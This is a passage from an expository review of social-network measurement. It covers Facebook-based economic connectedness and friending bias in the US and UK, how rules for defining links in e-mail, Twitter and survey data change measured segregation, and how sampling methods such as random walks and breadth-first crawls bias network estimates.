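On average, 38.8% of low-SES people's friends had high SES, compared with 70.6% of high-SES people's friends. Dividing the first figure by high-SES people's 50% share of the population gives an economic connectedness of $0.388/0.5=0.776$, which means that high-SES people were 22.4% rarer among low-SES people's friends than in the population. But high-SES people also had 25.4% more Facebook friends than low-SES people, so they would make up 55.6% of everyone's friends if people formed friendships regardless of SES. The 38.8% figure is 30.2% below that benchmark.

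### Exposure and friending bias

In *Social capital II* (2022), the companion paper, Chetty and colleagues ask how much of the gap comes from the people someone meets and how much from whom they befriend among them. Exposure is the high-SES share of a group, such as a school, divided by 0.5. Friending bias is

$$1-\frac{\text{high-SES share of a person's friends in the group}}{\text{high-SES share of the group}}.$$

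In a school where 60% of pupils have high SES, exposure is 1.2. If 45% of a low-SES pupil's school friends have high SES, friending bias is $1-0.45/0.6=0.25$, and the pupil's economic connectedness within the school is $1.2\times(1-0.25)=0.9$. Friending bias is a form of homophily, not a measurement error, and Chetty and colleagues stress that it need not reflect anyone's preferences. For example, teaching pupils in separate tracks can produce it.

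"Social capital II: determinants of economic connectedness" assigned friendships to six kinds of setting, using profiles and group memberships. For people of low socioeconomic status, friending bias averaged 0.17 in neighbourhoods and −0.03 in religious groups. Members of religious groups showed more friending bias in their other settings, so differences in who joins these groups don't fully explain the low figure.

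In this analysis, the average low-SES person had a connectedness of 0.83, and the average high-SES person had 1.53. If low-SES people made friends in the same mix of settings as high-SES people, 12% of the gap would close. If they also had the same exposure in each setting, their connectedness would reach 1.21, closing 54% of the gap in total. The remaining 46% is due to friending bias. Because exposure and friending bias are multiplied together, taking the steps in a different order could give a somewhat different split.

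### The link to income mobility and the objections to it

Across US counties, economic connectedness has a correlation of 0.65 with upward mobility, measured as the average adult income rank of children whose parents were at the 25th percentile. High-SES people made up 49% of low-SES people's friends in Minneapolis and 32% in Indianapolis. Children from low-income families reached the 43rd income percentile on average in Minneapolis (about $34,300 a year at age 35) and the 34th in Indianapolis ($24,700). Other measures, such as how tightly knit friendships are or how many people volunteer, had much weaker relationships with mobility. Median household income no longer predicted mobility once the analysis included connectedness.

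Because a correlation between places doesn't show that friendships raise incomes, Chetty and colleagues compared connectedness with earlier estimates of each county's causal effect, which compare children who moved there at different ages. The correlation was 0.44. This is decent evidence that growing up in a well-connected county helps poor children, but such counties may have other advantages. Chetty and colleagues found that connectedness remained a strong predictor after they controlled for the strongest known alternatives, and they called for more work on whether the friendships themselves are responsible.

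The sociologist Richard Alba objected that the Chetty et al. papers on social networks were likely to influence policy despite their unacknowledged limitations. *Nature* rejected his critique because it did not challenge the papers' conclusions enough, according to *some concerns about the recent chetty et al study on social networks* (2022), the blog post that published it.

Chetty and colleagues compared the incomes of children born between 1978 and 1983 with friendships recorded in May 2022, when those children were adults. Places with high mobility could therefore have more cross-class friendships because people who moved up kept their old friends. To address this, Chetty and colleagues used two measures of childhood connectedness. One uses Facebook friends who attended the same high school, ranked by their parents' SES, and its correlation with mobility is 0.44. The other uses mutual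 follows between Instagram users aged 13 to 17, and its correlation is 0.62.

The high-school measure depends heavily on how links form and persist on Facebook. Facebook did not exist when these people were at school, so the measure counts classmates who were Facebook friends in 2022. It leaves out school friends who lost touch before joining and includes classmates who barely spoke at school but later accepted a friend suggestion. It also covers only the 27% of the sample whom Chetty and colleagues could match to a school and a parent. The Instagram measure avoids inferring school friendships from later links, but it describes teenagers born around 2007, so it is informative about the older cohorts only if the differences between places have been stable.

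### What a platform-made link could distort

Suppose 35% of a low-SES person's real friends have high SES, and the platform's friend suggestions add one link for every four real ones, with 55% of the added links going to high-SES people. The recorded share is then $0.8\times35\%+0.2\times55\%=39\%$. If suggestions raised the share equally everywhere, measured connectedness would be too high in every county, but its correlation with mobility would not change. The distortion could create a false correlation only if it varied with mobility across counties. Platform effects are therefore more likely to distort the measured level of connectedness than its correlation with mobility.

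Chetty and colleagues repeated their analysis using only each person's ten closest friends, judged by likes, tags, wall posts and comments. A one-percentile-point increase in a person's SES rank is associated with a 0.44-point increase in the average rank of all their friends and a 0.46-point increase in that of their ten closest. County values from the two versions correlate at 0.99, so dormant links and suggested links that people never use can't be driving the results. But public activity on Facebook isn't an independent measure of closeness, since the site influences whose posts people see and comment on.

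A comparison with Add Health, a representative survey in which US students named their close friends, is stronger evidence because the data come from outside Facebook. The slope relating students' parental SES to that of their high-school friends was 0.31 in both sources, which supports the Facebook estimate of overall class homophily among school friends. The survey covers about 20,000 students at 132 schools, too few to test the differences between counties, and does not cover friendships formed in adulthood.

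Chetty and colleagues report that their sample's coverage did not vary systematically with the income or demographics of a place, and that 53.6% of the sample were women. To test the SES model, they replaced it with the median income of each person's ZIP code and got similar results. This check matters because the model uses data on Facebook use, and heavier users tend to have more friends. They also split the data in half at random and found that the county values from the two halves agreed almost perfectly (0.999). This shows only that the sample is large, since both halves would share any distortion that Facebook introduces.

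*Online Appendix & Additional Results for The Determinants of Social Connectedness* (2020), a study of links between European regions, found that measures based on old and recent Facebook friendships were highly correlated. It presents this as evidence that the links resemble real networks and aren't mainly recent online-only contacts. But Facebook had been suggesting friends since 2008, so the old friendships may include suggested ones too.

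Two parts of the American results are less secure. If high-SES people have 25.4% more Facebook friends partly because they use the site more, the benchmark of 55.6% is too high, and the real shortfall of high-SES friends is between 22.4% and 30.2%. The 100-friend minimum also excludes people with few links, who may be light users or socially isolated, and no analysis within the sample can show what their friendships look like.

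Friend suggestions could also distort the split between exposure and friending bias. If suggestions favour people with many mutual friends, they will tend to link pupils within the same cliques and classes, and the extra links will look like friending bias. There is less outside evidence on this split, though earlier surveys also found little class homophily in religious groups. Chetty and colleagues say that their analysis does not show how online networks affect exposure or friending bias.

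### The United Kingdom study

Harris, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Social Capital in the United Kingdom*, applied the method to 20.5 million British users aged 25 to 64, again with a minimum of 100 friends. The sample covers about 58% of that age group, compared with 84% in the American sample, and slightly over-represents women and younger adults. Across English local authorities, connectedness had a correlation of 0.57 with the earnings at age 28 of people who had received free school meals as children.

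The size of the effect is less settled than its direction. Harris and colleagues estimate that a poor child who grows up in an area at the 90th percentile of connectedness earns £2,924 a year more than one who grows up in an area at the 10th. They report this difference as both 28% and 38%. The RSA, a charity that published an earlier summary of the project, put the gain from growing up in areas with a lot of mixing at about £5,000.

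In Britain, friending bias accounts for 59% of the gap between high- and low-SES people, compared with 46% in the United States. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Harris and colleagues used nine settings instead of six and could assign only 22% of friendships to any of them. Looking only at close friends also changes the result more in Britain than in the United States. In the British data, the slope between a person's SES rank and that of their friends is 0.17 for all friends and 0.21 for close ones, so the full friend list understates how much close friendships follow class.

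Both slopes are far below the American 0.44, but Britain may not be that much more mixed. In a survey of 2,138 people in the sample, predicted SES correlated at only 0.39 with reported household income. Harris and colleagues point out that SES and income are different things, so this doesn't measure the model's error directly, but errors in SES do flatten the slope. If a model puts each person in the correct half with probability $a$, its errors are independent, and both halves have similar numbers of friends, then the measured gap between their shares of high-SES friends is $(2a-1)^2$ times the real one. At 80% accuracy, it would be only 36% of the real gap.

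The strongest predictor of mobility in the British data was the long-tie ratio, the fraction of low-SES people's friendships in which the two friends have no mutual friends. Its correlation with mobility was 0.70, while the equivalent American measure was only weakly related to mobility. This ratio is much more sensitive to platform effects than connectedness. It ranges only from 3.3% at the 10th percentile of local authorities to 5.5% at the 90th, so small errors could change the ranking of many areas. A friend suggestion that links two friends of friends can never create a long tie, and it can turn existing long ties into ordinary ones. Missing members have the opposite effect, because if the only mutual friend of Ana and Ben never joined Facebook, their friendship counts as a long tie. The number of users in each area correlates closely with its population (0.93), which limits this problem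 but doesn't remove it, because areas can also differ in how many friends people add.

Researchers are now extending the method to places where these checks are harder to repeat. A talk announced by the Network Science Institute (2025) covers economic connectedness among 1.7 billion Facebook users in nearly 200 countries and territories, and again reports an association with mobility. Facebook's reach varies far more between countries than between American counties, so the American checks on coverage offer little support for comparisons between countries.

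## Choosing what counts as a link

Chetty and colleagues treated every Facebook friendship as a link, so they mostly relied on the platform's own definition. Researchers who start from e-mail logs, retweets, phone records or Bluetooth scans have to choose a rule for turning those records into links. For example, someone who exchanges 3 e-mails a year with one colleague and 300 with another has two links if one e-mail a year is enough, but only one if the rule requires ten.

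Each rule for what counts as a link combines several choices. The researcher picks a kind of record, which may be a declared tie (a friend or a follow), an interaction (a message, a comment or a call) or a shared membership (the same class or club). Some benchmark datasets also link people whose features are similar. With interactions, the researcher also has to set a minimum number, decide whether both people must take part, and choose the period over which to count.

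### Thresholds in e-mail networks

*Inferring Relevant Social Networks from Interpersonal Communication* (De Choudhury, Mason and colleagues, 2010) separates two problems that these choices raise. The inference problem is that researchers cannot see social ties and have to infer them from events such as e-mails. The relevance problem is that there is no single true network to infer, because each definition of a tie produces its own network and different networks matter for different social processes.

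A researcher could reasonably link two people if either wrote to the other in the past year, if each wrote to the other in the past week, or if each wrote to the other every week for a year. De Choudhury and colleagues suggest the every-week rule for a study of trusted peers and the past-week rule for a study of how information spreads in the short term. They complain that researchers usually pick one rule and study the resulting network, and so never learn whether another rule would have suited their question better.

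To see how much the rule matters, they took two years of e-mail logs from a large US university and kept the 19,817 people who had sent at least one e-mail in each of six semesters. These people exchanged about 1.1 million e-mails. A second dataset, which US regulators made public after investigating the energy company Enron, contains a similar number of e-mails among 4,736 people between 1998 and 2002. For each pair, they computed a weight,

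$$w^{s}_{ij}=\sqrt{w_{ij}\,w_{ji}},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of e-mails a year from person $i$ to person $j$. This is the geometric mean of the traffic in the two directions, and it punishes imbalance. If Ana sends Ben 26 e-mails a year and he sends 26 back, their weight is 26. If she sends 50 and he sends 2, the total is the same but the weight is 10. An administrator who writes to everyone and gets no replies has a weight of zero with all of them. Two people get a link if their weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

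De Choudhury and colleagues varied $\tau$ from 0.5 to 50. The averages below come from the university data and cover only people who still have at least one link.

| Threshold $\tau$ (e-mails a year) | Mean degree | Mean number of people within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.3 | 1,845 |
| 5 | 25.3 | 956 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 78 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 2 |

Earlier studies had used rules close to $\tau=0.5$, 5 and 15. The average person at the same university would have 39 contacts under one of these rules and fewer than 3 under another.

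A higher threshold also changes the shape of the network, because it cuts the links between clusters first. De Choudhury and colleagues counted the separate groups that a person's contacts form once that person is removed from the network. The average fell from 6.2 at $\tau=5$ to 2.5 at $\tau=15$. They conclude that links between clusters are weaker than links within them, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter had proposed.

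This matters for fairness if the clusters coincide with social groups and people write less often to friends outside their group. De Choudhury and colleagues did not compute a cross-group share at different thresholds, so the effect is an inference here, but the constructed network shows how large it could be. It has 600 friendships within group A, 100 within group B and 200 between the groups. Suppose that 60% of within-group friends exchange enough messages to pass a threshold, but only 30% of cross-group friends do. The record then has 360, 60 and 60 links. Although the friendships are unchanged, the recorded cross-group share falls from 22.2% to 12.5%, and the mixing odds ratio rises from 6 to 24. The average number of links per person falls from 20 to 9 in group B and from 17.5 to 9.75 in group A, so the minority now appears less connected than the majority.

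De Choudhury and colleagues propose choosing the threshold whose network best predicts something the researcher can observe. They trained one classifier to predict each person's gender and another to predict their status (such as student or staff), using the person's position in the network and the attributes of their contacts. They also predicted how many e-mails people would send in future, and tested whether the network's clusters matched the university's schools. Accuracy peaked at $\tau=10$ for gender, 7.5 for status and future e-mails, and 5 for schools. These thresholds improved accuracy by up to 30% over a network that links any two people who exchanged at least one e-mail. The best thresholds for the Enron e-mails were similar, between 2.5 and 10.

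A threshold of 5 to 10 e-mails a year each way is therefore a sensible default for this kind of prediction, but a poor one for measuring segregation. De Choudhury and colleagues point out that all of their tasks may rely on homophily. Choosing the threshold that best predicts people's gender from their contacts will tend to favour networks in which people link within their gender. If a researcher then reported strong gender segregation using that threshold, part of it would come from the choice of threshold.

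### Friend lists and interactions on Facebook

Wilson and colleagues applied the same idea to the Facebook profiles they had crawled. In their interaction graphs, a friendship counts as a link only if the two people interacted at least $n$ times within a period $t$. They set $n=1$ and compared four periods: the whole history of the site, a year, six months and two months.

The interaction graphs had a larger diameter, the number of steps between the two people who are farthest apart, and fewer users with very many links. Clustering, the fraction of a person's friends who are also friends with each other, fell by more than half. These differences grew as the period got shorter. In a simulation of an e-mail filter that lets through anything from friends and friends of friends, up to 40% less spam got through on the interaction graphs than on the friendship network when there were few spammers.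 News and job tips travel along the same kinds of path, so estimates of access to information probably depend on the definition of a link too, although Wilson and colleagues did not compare groups.

They also report that interaction graphs have higher "assortativity", which a reader could easily mistake for segregation. Their coefficient is the correlation between the degrees of linked people, so it rises when well-connected users link mostly to other well-connected users. It doesn't measure linking by gender, ethnicity or any other social group, so it isn't comparable with the coefficient $r$ for groups described earlier.

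Counting interactions also gives more weight to heavy users. The 10% of users with the most friends accounted for half of all interactions, and 1% of users wrote 20% of the Wall posts. These data include only public interactions, so a group whose members mostly use private messages would look poorly connected.

Some of the differences between places in the study's data come from coverage, which varied by region. The data include 56% of users and 43% of links overall, but 51% and 26% in London, 45% and 16% in New York, and 61% and 71% in Australia. The study also dropped links to users in other regional networks, so immigrants with many friends abroad may have lost more links than other users, but it did not test this.

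In *On the Evolution of User Interaction in Facebook*, Viswanath, Mislove and colleagues studied Wall posts among 60,290 users in New Orleans, the regional network in which Malik and Pfeffer estimated the effect of friend suggestions. Only 12.2% of friend links had at least one Wall post between the two people. Most of the active pairs barely interacted, and among pairs with five posts or fewer in their first year, 54% had exchanged a birthday message. Facebook reminds users of their friends' birthdays, so a rule that requires just one interaction would still let the platform influence which links count, through its reminders instead of its friend suggestions.

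The choice of period affects which pairs count as linked. Viswanath and colleagues found that, on average, only 45% of the pairs who interacted in one 90-day period interacted again in the next, yet many overall properties of the network stayed stable for two years. Group averages may therefore change less than individual rankings when the period changes, though the study did not compare groups.

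### Retweets and mentions

*Political Polarization on Twitter* (Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues, 2011) directly measures how much the definition of a link can change the measured segregation between political groups. The study built two networks from about 250,000 tweets with political hashtags, posted in the six weeks before the 2010 US midterm elections. In the retweet network, a link runs from the user who posted a tweet to a user who rebroadcast it. In the mention network, a link runs from a user to anyone they named in a tweet, including in replies. Conover and colleagues read the tweets of 1,000 random users who appeared in both networks and labelled each user as left, right or undecidable.

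An algorithm then divided each network into two clusters using only the links. In the retweet network, 93% of one cluster leaned right and 80% of the other leaned left. In the mention network, 98% of users fell into a single cluster, with 40% on the left and 52% on the right. Modularity, which is the numerator of the formula for $r$ with clusters in place of social groups, was 0.48 for retweets and 0.17 for mentions. Because the networks differ in size, Conover and colleagues also shuffled each network's links 1,000 times while keeping everyone's degree. Modularity was 11 standard deviations above the shuffled average for retweets and 2 above for mentions.

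The link counts between labelled users show the contrast more plainly. Conover and colleagues divided the number of links between the two sides by the number expected if people linked without regard to politics. The ratio for links from left to right was 0.68 for mentions and 0.05 for retweets, and from right to left it was 0.77 and 0.03. Their ratios imply that about 58% of the labelled users leaned left, so about 44% of the mention links from right-leaning users went to left-leaning ones ($0.77\times0.58$), compared with less than 2% of the retweet links. A researcher would therefore find almost total separation using the retweets but a fair amount of contact using the mentions.

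The retweet and mention networks are both accurate, but they record different behavior. People mostly retweet what they agree with, whereas a mention can be a question, a correction or an insult. Conover and colleagues saw many disparaging tweets, and they suggest that some users deliberately added their opponents' hashtags to reach them, which provoked replies. Mentions are therefore decent evidence that people on the two sides encountered each other, but weak evidence of goodwill. The contrast between the networks was found among politically active users in 2010, and its size may differ elsewhere.

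### Gender and class gaps under different definitions

In *The Developmental Process of Peer Support Networks*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2021) report a gender gap that reverses direction. They asked 913 pupils in 28 Chinese junior high school classes who their friends were and whom they asked for help with worries or problems. Pupils could name as many classmates as they liked.

When asked about friends, boys named more people than girls did (7.2 against 5.7) and were named slightly more often (6.7 times on average against 6.2). When asked about help, girls named more people than boys did (2.5 against 2.0) and were named much more often (2.6 times against 1.9). A year later, girls' lead as helpers had grown to 2.4 against 1.5, and boys' lead as friends had nearly vanished. If a school recruited its most-named pupils as peer mentors, the friendship question would probably favour boys a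 little and the help question would favour girls by a wide margin. This is an inference from the averages, since Wang and colleagues did not report which pupils were named most.

Segregation by sex also differed between the two networks. In the first year, about 83% of friendship links and 90% of help links joined pupils of the same sex. The gap is larger in the mixing odds ratio, which, computed from the class averages, is about 24 for friendship and 95 for help. In the second year it is about 16 and 40. These values are rough because the averages are rounded, but the help network is clearly more segregated.

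In the same data, a reciprocity rule, which counts a link only when both pupils name each other, would remove most pairs. The average class had 149 pairs in which at least one pupil named the other as a friend and 55 in which both did, so the rule would remove 63% of the friendship pairs. For help, the numbers were 57 and 16, a reduction of 72%. Wang and colleagues do not report the gender gap among mutual pairs.

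Friendly and hostile ties can follow opposite patterns. *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?* (2026) compares friendship with rejection among school pupils and finds that friendships within a gender and rejections between genders were both more common than chance would produce. Mixing by socioeconomic status was close to random. A message log doesn't usually separate friends from enemies, so it would probably make a school look less segregated by gender than a friendship survey would.

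Psylla, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2017), in *The role of gender in social network organization*, recorded several kinds of contact among the same 166 women and 601 men, first-year students at the Technical University of Denmark. Phones given to the students logged calls, texts and, through Bluetooth, which other participants were nearby, and the researchers also had the students' Facebook activity. In a typical month, about 40% of all pairs of students came near each other, 2 to 3% connected as Facebook friends, and fewer than 1% called, texted or interacted on Facebook.

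Women had significantly more contacts than men by phone and on Facebook, but about the same number in the proximity data, so whether a researcher finds a gender gap in degree depends on which record defines a link. To test for homophily, Psylla and colleagues shuffled the students' genders at random and compared the real network with the shuffled ones. In every record, women linked to other women more than expected by chance, while men linked to other men more than expected only in phone contacts. Women were about a fifth of the participants, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of gender from that of being a minority. The timetable also determined much of who was near whom.

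Even a face-to-face record and a friend list from the same school overlap only partly. *Contact Patterns in a High School* compared contacts from wearable sensors with Facebook friendships for 4,515 pairs of students. About 750 pairs had both kinds of link, 690 had only the Facebook one and 370 had only the face-to-face one. The Facebook data came from 17 students who shared their friend lists, so the figures may not hold for the whole school.

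The class gap in friendships is less sensitive to the definition, at least in the United States, where counting only close friends barely changed the slope between people's SES rank and their friends' rank. In Britain, the same restriction raised the slope by nearly a quarter. But Chetty and colleagues identified close friends in the United States by counting public interactions, while Harris and colleagues, studying Britain, used an internal Facebook measure that they describe as validated against survey answers about closeness. Some of the difference between the countries may therefore come from how each study defined a close friend.

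Defining links by shared membership would change the class gap much more. If a researcher links everyone who attends the same school or works for the same employer, friending bias within those settings is zero by construction, because each person is linked to everyone else in the setting. In Britain, Harris and colleagues attribute 59% of the gap in connectedness to friending bias, 32% to differences in exposure within settings, and 9% to the mix of settings in which people make friends. Their breakdown suggests that a network of shared memberships would miss more than half of the gap, though they did not build such a network. Chetty and colleagues make a related point about studies that use mobile phone locations, which show whether rich and poor people are in the same places but not whether they interact.

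### E-mail links and survey answers

A survey seems the natural way to check a linking rule, since it asks people directly about their relationships. In *Methods for Inferring Health-Related Social Networks among Coworkers from Online Communication Patterns*, Matthews, DeWan and Rula (2013) did this at Healthways, a healthcare company with 2,468 employees. The survey asked which colleagues people spent free time with, would discuss personal matters with, would ask about health and would join for an outside activity. People could name up to five colleagues for each question.

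Matthews and colleagues then built three networks from five months of the company's e-mail, tuning each to match the survey as closely as possible. The first linked pairs of people who exchanged more than two e-mails a week, counting only e-mails with a single recipient. The second used nine features of a pair's e-mail traffic to estimate the probability of a survey tie, and linked the pairs with the highest estimates. The third linked each person to their 13 most frequent correspondents. Each network's correlation with the survey network was between 0.35 and 0.37.

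| Network | Median degree | Survey ties recovered | Similarity in body mass between linked people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 4 | | 0.27 |
| More than two e-mails a week | 8 | 45% | 0.24 |
| Estimated probability | 9 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Top 13 correspondents | 14 | 54% | 0.48 |

The last column gives a coefficient that is 0 if people's body mass index is unrelated to that of their contacts and 1 if each person deviates from the company average as much as their contacts do. Two rules that match the survey equally well give coefficients that differ by a factor of two. A company measuring how far obesity clusters among its staff would therefore get very different answers from the same e-mail archive, depending on the rule it used.

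For each survey tie that the e-mail networks recovered, they contained two to four links that the survey did not. Fewer than 0.6% of the pairs without a survey tie had an e-mail link, but there were 333 such pairs for every survey tie, so even this low rate produced many extra links. The e-mail networks also poorly predicted who was well connected in the survey. Someone one standard deviation above average in e-mail links was only 0.24 to 0.36 of a standard deviation above average in survey links. Top-k lists from the two sources would therefore differ in many of their members, and could easily differ in their minority share too, although Matthews and colleagues did not compute such lists.

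The best threshold at Healthways also suggests that a threshold may not carry over from one study to another. More than two e-mails a week is over 100 a year in total, or about 50 each way if the traffic is balanced. De Choudhury and colleagues found their best predictions at 5 to 10 a year each way. The relevance problem arises here because the two teams optimised for different things in different organisations.

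Frequent e-mail may not indicate friendship. Wuchty and Uzzi (2011), in *Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps*, compared six months of e-mail at a professional services firm with a survey in which employees named their professional, social and mentoring contacts. Friends exchanged less e-mail than professional contacts did, and less than people who did not name each other. Friends replied faster, in 6.8 hours on average, compared with 10.8 for professional contacts and 49 for people with no reported tie. Requiring a minimum number of messages therefore tends to keep colleagues and drop friends, and a rule based on response times would separate them better.

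Wuchty and Uzzi also tested two rules from earlier studies. Requiring at least 30 messages, with at least 5 of them reciprocated, recovered 84% of the survey ties and wrongly linked 23% of the other pairs. Requiring a geometric mean of at least one message recovered 97% but wrongly linked 69%.

Judging the e-mail network against the survey assumes that the survey is right, and surveys err too. Only 1,159 people at Healthways answered, and another 1,198 entered the network because a respondent named them. The survey could not record a tie between two people who both failed to answer, however close they were, and such pairs make up about a quarter of all pairs in the survey network. When Matthews and colleagues kept only respondents, the correlation between the e-mail and survey networks rose to between 0.43 and 0.45, so some of the apparent error in the e-mail network came from the survey.

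Wuchty and Uzzi found that their results barely changed when they deleted up to half of the survey ties at random. This suggests that careless omissions matter little, but fairness measures are distorted most when omissions differ between groups, and neither study compared e-mail with survey answers separately for men and women or for different ethnic groups. Limits on the number of names could make omissions differ in this way. The boys in Wang and colleagues' classes named 7.2 friends on average and the girls 5.7. If the questionnaire had stopped at five names, as each question at Healthways did, most of that gap would probably have disappeared from the data.

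## Crawling and sampling a network

Even after researchers decide what counts as a link, they can rarely collect every link. *On the bias of BFS* (Kurant, Markopoulou and Thiran, 2010) estimated that crawling all of Facebook, which then had over 250 million active users, would require downloading about 50 terabytes of web pages. Most studies therefore use only part of a network. If a platform chooses that part, outsiders may not know the rule it used. Researchers who draw their own sample know the sampling rule, so they can often work out how it changes a fairness measure and sometimes correct for it.

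### Five ways to collect part of a network

Each of these procedures stops once it has collected a set number of people, $K$.

- Random nodes: pick $K$ people at random from a complete list. Keep every link between two chosen people.
- Random links: draw links at random and add the two people at the ends of each. Keep only the links drawn, even if other links exist between the people collected.
- Breadth-first search (BFS): visit one person and put their contacts in a queue. Visit whoever has waited longest, add that person's new contacts to the end of the queue, and repeat. Keep every link between two visited people.
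- Snowball: start from a random person and collect everyone within a fixed number of steps, usually two, then start again from someone else if more people are needed. Keep every link between two collected people. In an older version, each person names a fixed number of contacts.
- Random walk: start anywhere, move to a randomly chosen contact of the current person, and repeat. The walk can return to people it has already visited. Keep every link between two visited people.

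Karimi and colleagues point out that ordinary data collection resembles these sampling procedures. Surveying a school's pupils resembles random node sampling, and building a network from phone calls resembles random link sampling. The last three procedures need no membership list, which makes them popular for studying online platforms and groups such as homeless people or illegal immigrants.

### Random nodes

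Suppose each person enters the sample with probability $p$, independently of everyone else. A link survives only if both of its ends do, which happens with probability $p^2$. A 10% sample of people therefore keeps about 1% of the links. With $n$ people and $L$ links in the full network, the mean degree in the sample is about

$$\frac{2p^2L}{pn}=p\,\frac{2L}{n},$$

or a tenth of the real mean degree when $p=0.1$. The same follows for an individual, since someone with 30 friends can expect only three of them to be in the sample.

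This kind of sampling distorts mixing measures much less than it distorts degrees. If the constructed network were a thousand times larger, with 100,000 people and 900,000 friendships in the same proportions, a 10% sample would have about 10,000 people and 9,000 friendships. Of those friendships, 6,000 would be within group A, 1,000 within group B and 2,000 between the groups. The mean degree would fall from 17.5 to 1.75 in group A and from 20 to 2 in group B. The cross-group share would still be 22.2% and the mixing odds ratio would still be 6, because the sample keeps the same fraction of every kind of link.

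Many researchers clean their data by dropping sampled people who have no recorded friends, which can distort the comparison of degrees between groups. If degrees vary little within each group, this removes about 17% of the sampled members of A and 14% of those of B. The mean degrees of those who remain are about 2.12 and 2.31, so B's lead in mean degree shrinks from 14% to 9%.

Ajorlou, Mateos and Ruiz (2025), in *Dirichlet Meets Horvitz and Thompson*, tested how well samples recover homophily. Their estimator divides each sampled link's contribution by $\pi_{ij}$, the probability that the procedure includes that link:

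$$\widehat T=\sum_{\text{sampled links}}\frac{V_{ij}}{\pi_{ij}}.$$

If $V_{ij}$ is 1 for a cross-group link and 0 for any other link, $\widehat T$ estimates the number of cross-group links in the full network. Random node sampling gives every link the same $\pi_{ij}$, so the correction multiplies all counts by the same number and leaves their ratios unchanged.

In one study, researchers drew 200 random samples of 30% of the nodes from each of ten networks. On an Amazon network of 334,863 nodes, the estimates of the within-group share averaged 0.3808, against a true value of 0.3804. On the 251-node Wisconsin network, they averaged 0.28, against a true value of 0.21. A 30% sample of that network keeps only about 40 of its 450 links. Individual estimates also varied widely in larger networks when the sample was only 10% of the nodes. Random node sampling therefore works well for measuring segregation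 in a large network but poorly for a single school or village.

Dividing by $\pi_{ij}$ matters more when some links are more likely than others to enter the sample, and the researcher then has to know the probabilities. Ajorlou and colleagues give the example of tracing shortest paths between random pairs of nodes, which is more likely to include links that lie on many such paths. They could use only an approximate formula for that design.

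### Why a random walk favours well-connected people

A random walk visits people in proportion to their degree. To see why, suppose that at some moment the walker is at each person $j$ with probability $d_j/2L$, where $d_j$ is that person's degree. The walker then moves to each of $j$'s contacts with probability $1/d_j$. The probability of being at person $i$ after the move is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\frac{d_j}{2L}\,\frac{1}{d_j}=\frac{1}{2L}\sum_j A_{ij}=\frac{d_i}{2L},$$

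which is the probability the walker had of being at $i$ before the move. The distribution reproduces itself at every step. If the network is connected and its links have no direction, no other distribution does so, and over a long walk the fraction of time spent at each person settles at $d_i/2L$.

Suppose a network has 80 people with 10 friends each and 20 people with 40 friends each. Both groups have 800 link ends, so each receives half of the visits, although the smaller group is only 20% of the people. An unweighted average over the visits gives a mean degree of 25, but the true mean is 16.

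The remedy is to give each visit a weight of $1/d$. Gjoka, Kurant and colleagues (2009), in *A Walk in Facebook*, estimate the share of people with some attribute as

$$\hat p(\text{attribute})=\frac{\sum_{\text{visits to people with it}}1/d}{\sum_{\text{all visits}}1/d}.$$

In the example, the smaller group's weight is $0.5/40=0.0125$ and the larger group's is $0.5/10=0.05$. The smaller group's share is $0.0125/0.0625=20\%$, as it should be. The same weights give a mean degree of $1/0.0625=16$.

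The degree in this formula has to be the number of contacts the walker could have moved to. Suppose a profile displays 40 friends, but 20 of them hide their own friend lists and the crawler skips them. The person then receives visits in proportion to 20, so a weight of $1/40$ would count that person at half the proper value. If members of one group have more friends with hidden lists, using the displayed number would lower that group's estimated share.

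A variant named after Metropolis and Hastings removes the bias during the walk:

1. Pick one of the current person's contacts at random.
2. If the contact has no more friends than the current person, move there. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the current person's degree divided by the contact's degree.
3. If the move fails, stay and count the current person again.

In the example, a move from someone with 10 friends to someone with 40 succeeds one time in four, and a move in the other direction always succeeds. Overall, the chance of going from person $v$ to a friend $w$ in one step is $\min(1/d_v,1/d_w)$. This is the same in both directions, so in the long run the walk spends an equal share of its steps at each person. The repeated counts are needed because the walk reaches people with few friends less often but stays with them longer, so removing duplicates brings back part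 of the bias.

### Breadth-first crawls

A breadth-first crawl also favours well-connected people, because someone with many friends is on many lists and so enters the queue early. The size of the bias depends on how much of the network the crawl has covered. Kurant and colleagues worked it out for networks that are random apart from their degrees. They found that the chance that the crawl has reached a person of degree $d$ is

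$$1-(1-t)^d,$$

where $t$ rises from 0 at the start of the crawl to 1 when it has covered everyone. If the crawl has reached 10% of people with 20 friends, it has reached $1-0.9^{10}=65\%$ of people with 200.

The bias starts out equal to that of a random walk, then fades because the crawl never returns to anyone and begins to run out of popular people. In a large population with the degrees of the worked example, the smaller group makes up about half of the first people found, 47% when the crawl has covered 10% of the population, 35% when it has covered half, and 20% at the end. Snowball samples and other crawls without return visits follow the same curve in these random networks. A random link sample also follows it if $t$ is the fraction of links drawn.

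Several short crawls are more biased than one long crawl that collects the same number of people. Kurant and colleagues had started 28 crawls on Facebook partly because they expected this to reduce the bias. In simulations, the bias was also stronger when popular people tended to link to one another, as they do in most social networks.

### The measurements on Facebook

In April and May 2009, Gjoka and colleagues could check these methods against a truly random sample of Facebook users. Facebook identified users by 32-bit numbers, so the researchers generated about 18.5 million random numbers and queried the site to find which belonged to users. About 1.2 million did, and 984,000 of those users had at least one friend. Facebook moved to 64-bit numbers within weeks, which made this method impractical.

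The crawls started from 28 random users, and each crawl made 81,000 visits. Kurant and colleagues later added one long breadth-first crawl of 1.19 million users and applied the degree corrections.

| Method | Mean number of friends, unweighted | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random user numbers | 94.1 | |
| Metropolis–Hastings walks | 95.2 | none needed |
| Random walks | 338.0 | 93.9 |
| 28 short breadth-first crawls | 323.9 | 85.4 |
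| One long breadth-first crawl | 285.9 | 72.7 |

The unweighted random walk and the breadth-first crawls overstate the average by a factor of three or more. Reweighting removes nearly all of the random walk's error, because the $1/d$ rule holds for any connected, undirected network. The correction for breadth-first crawls leaves the long crawl's estimate 23% too low. It assumes that the network is random apart from its degrees, but a Facebook user's friends are often friends with each other. Gjoka and colleagues warn that such corrections will fail for networks with large-scale blocks. Networks divided by class or ethnicity can have that structure, so a corrected breadth-first crawl is a weak basis for comparing such groups.

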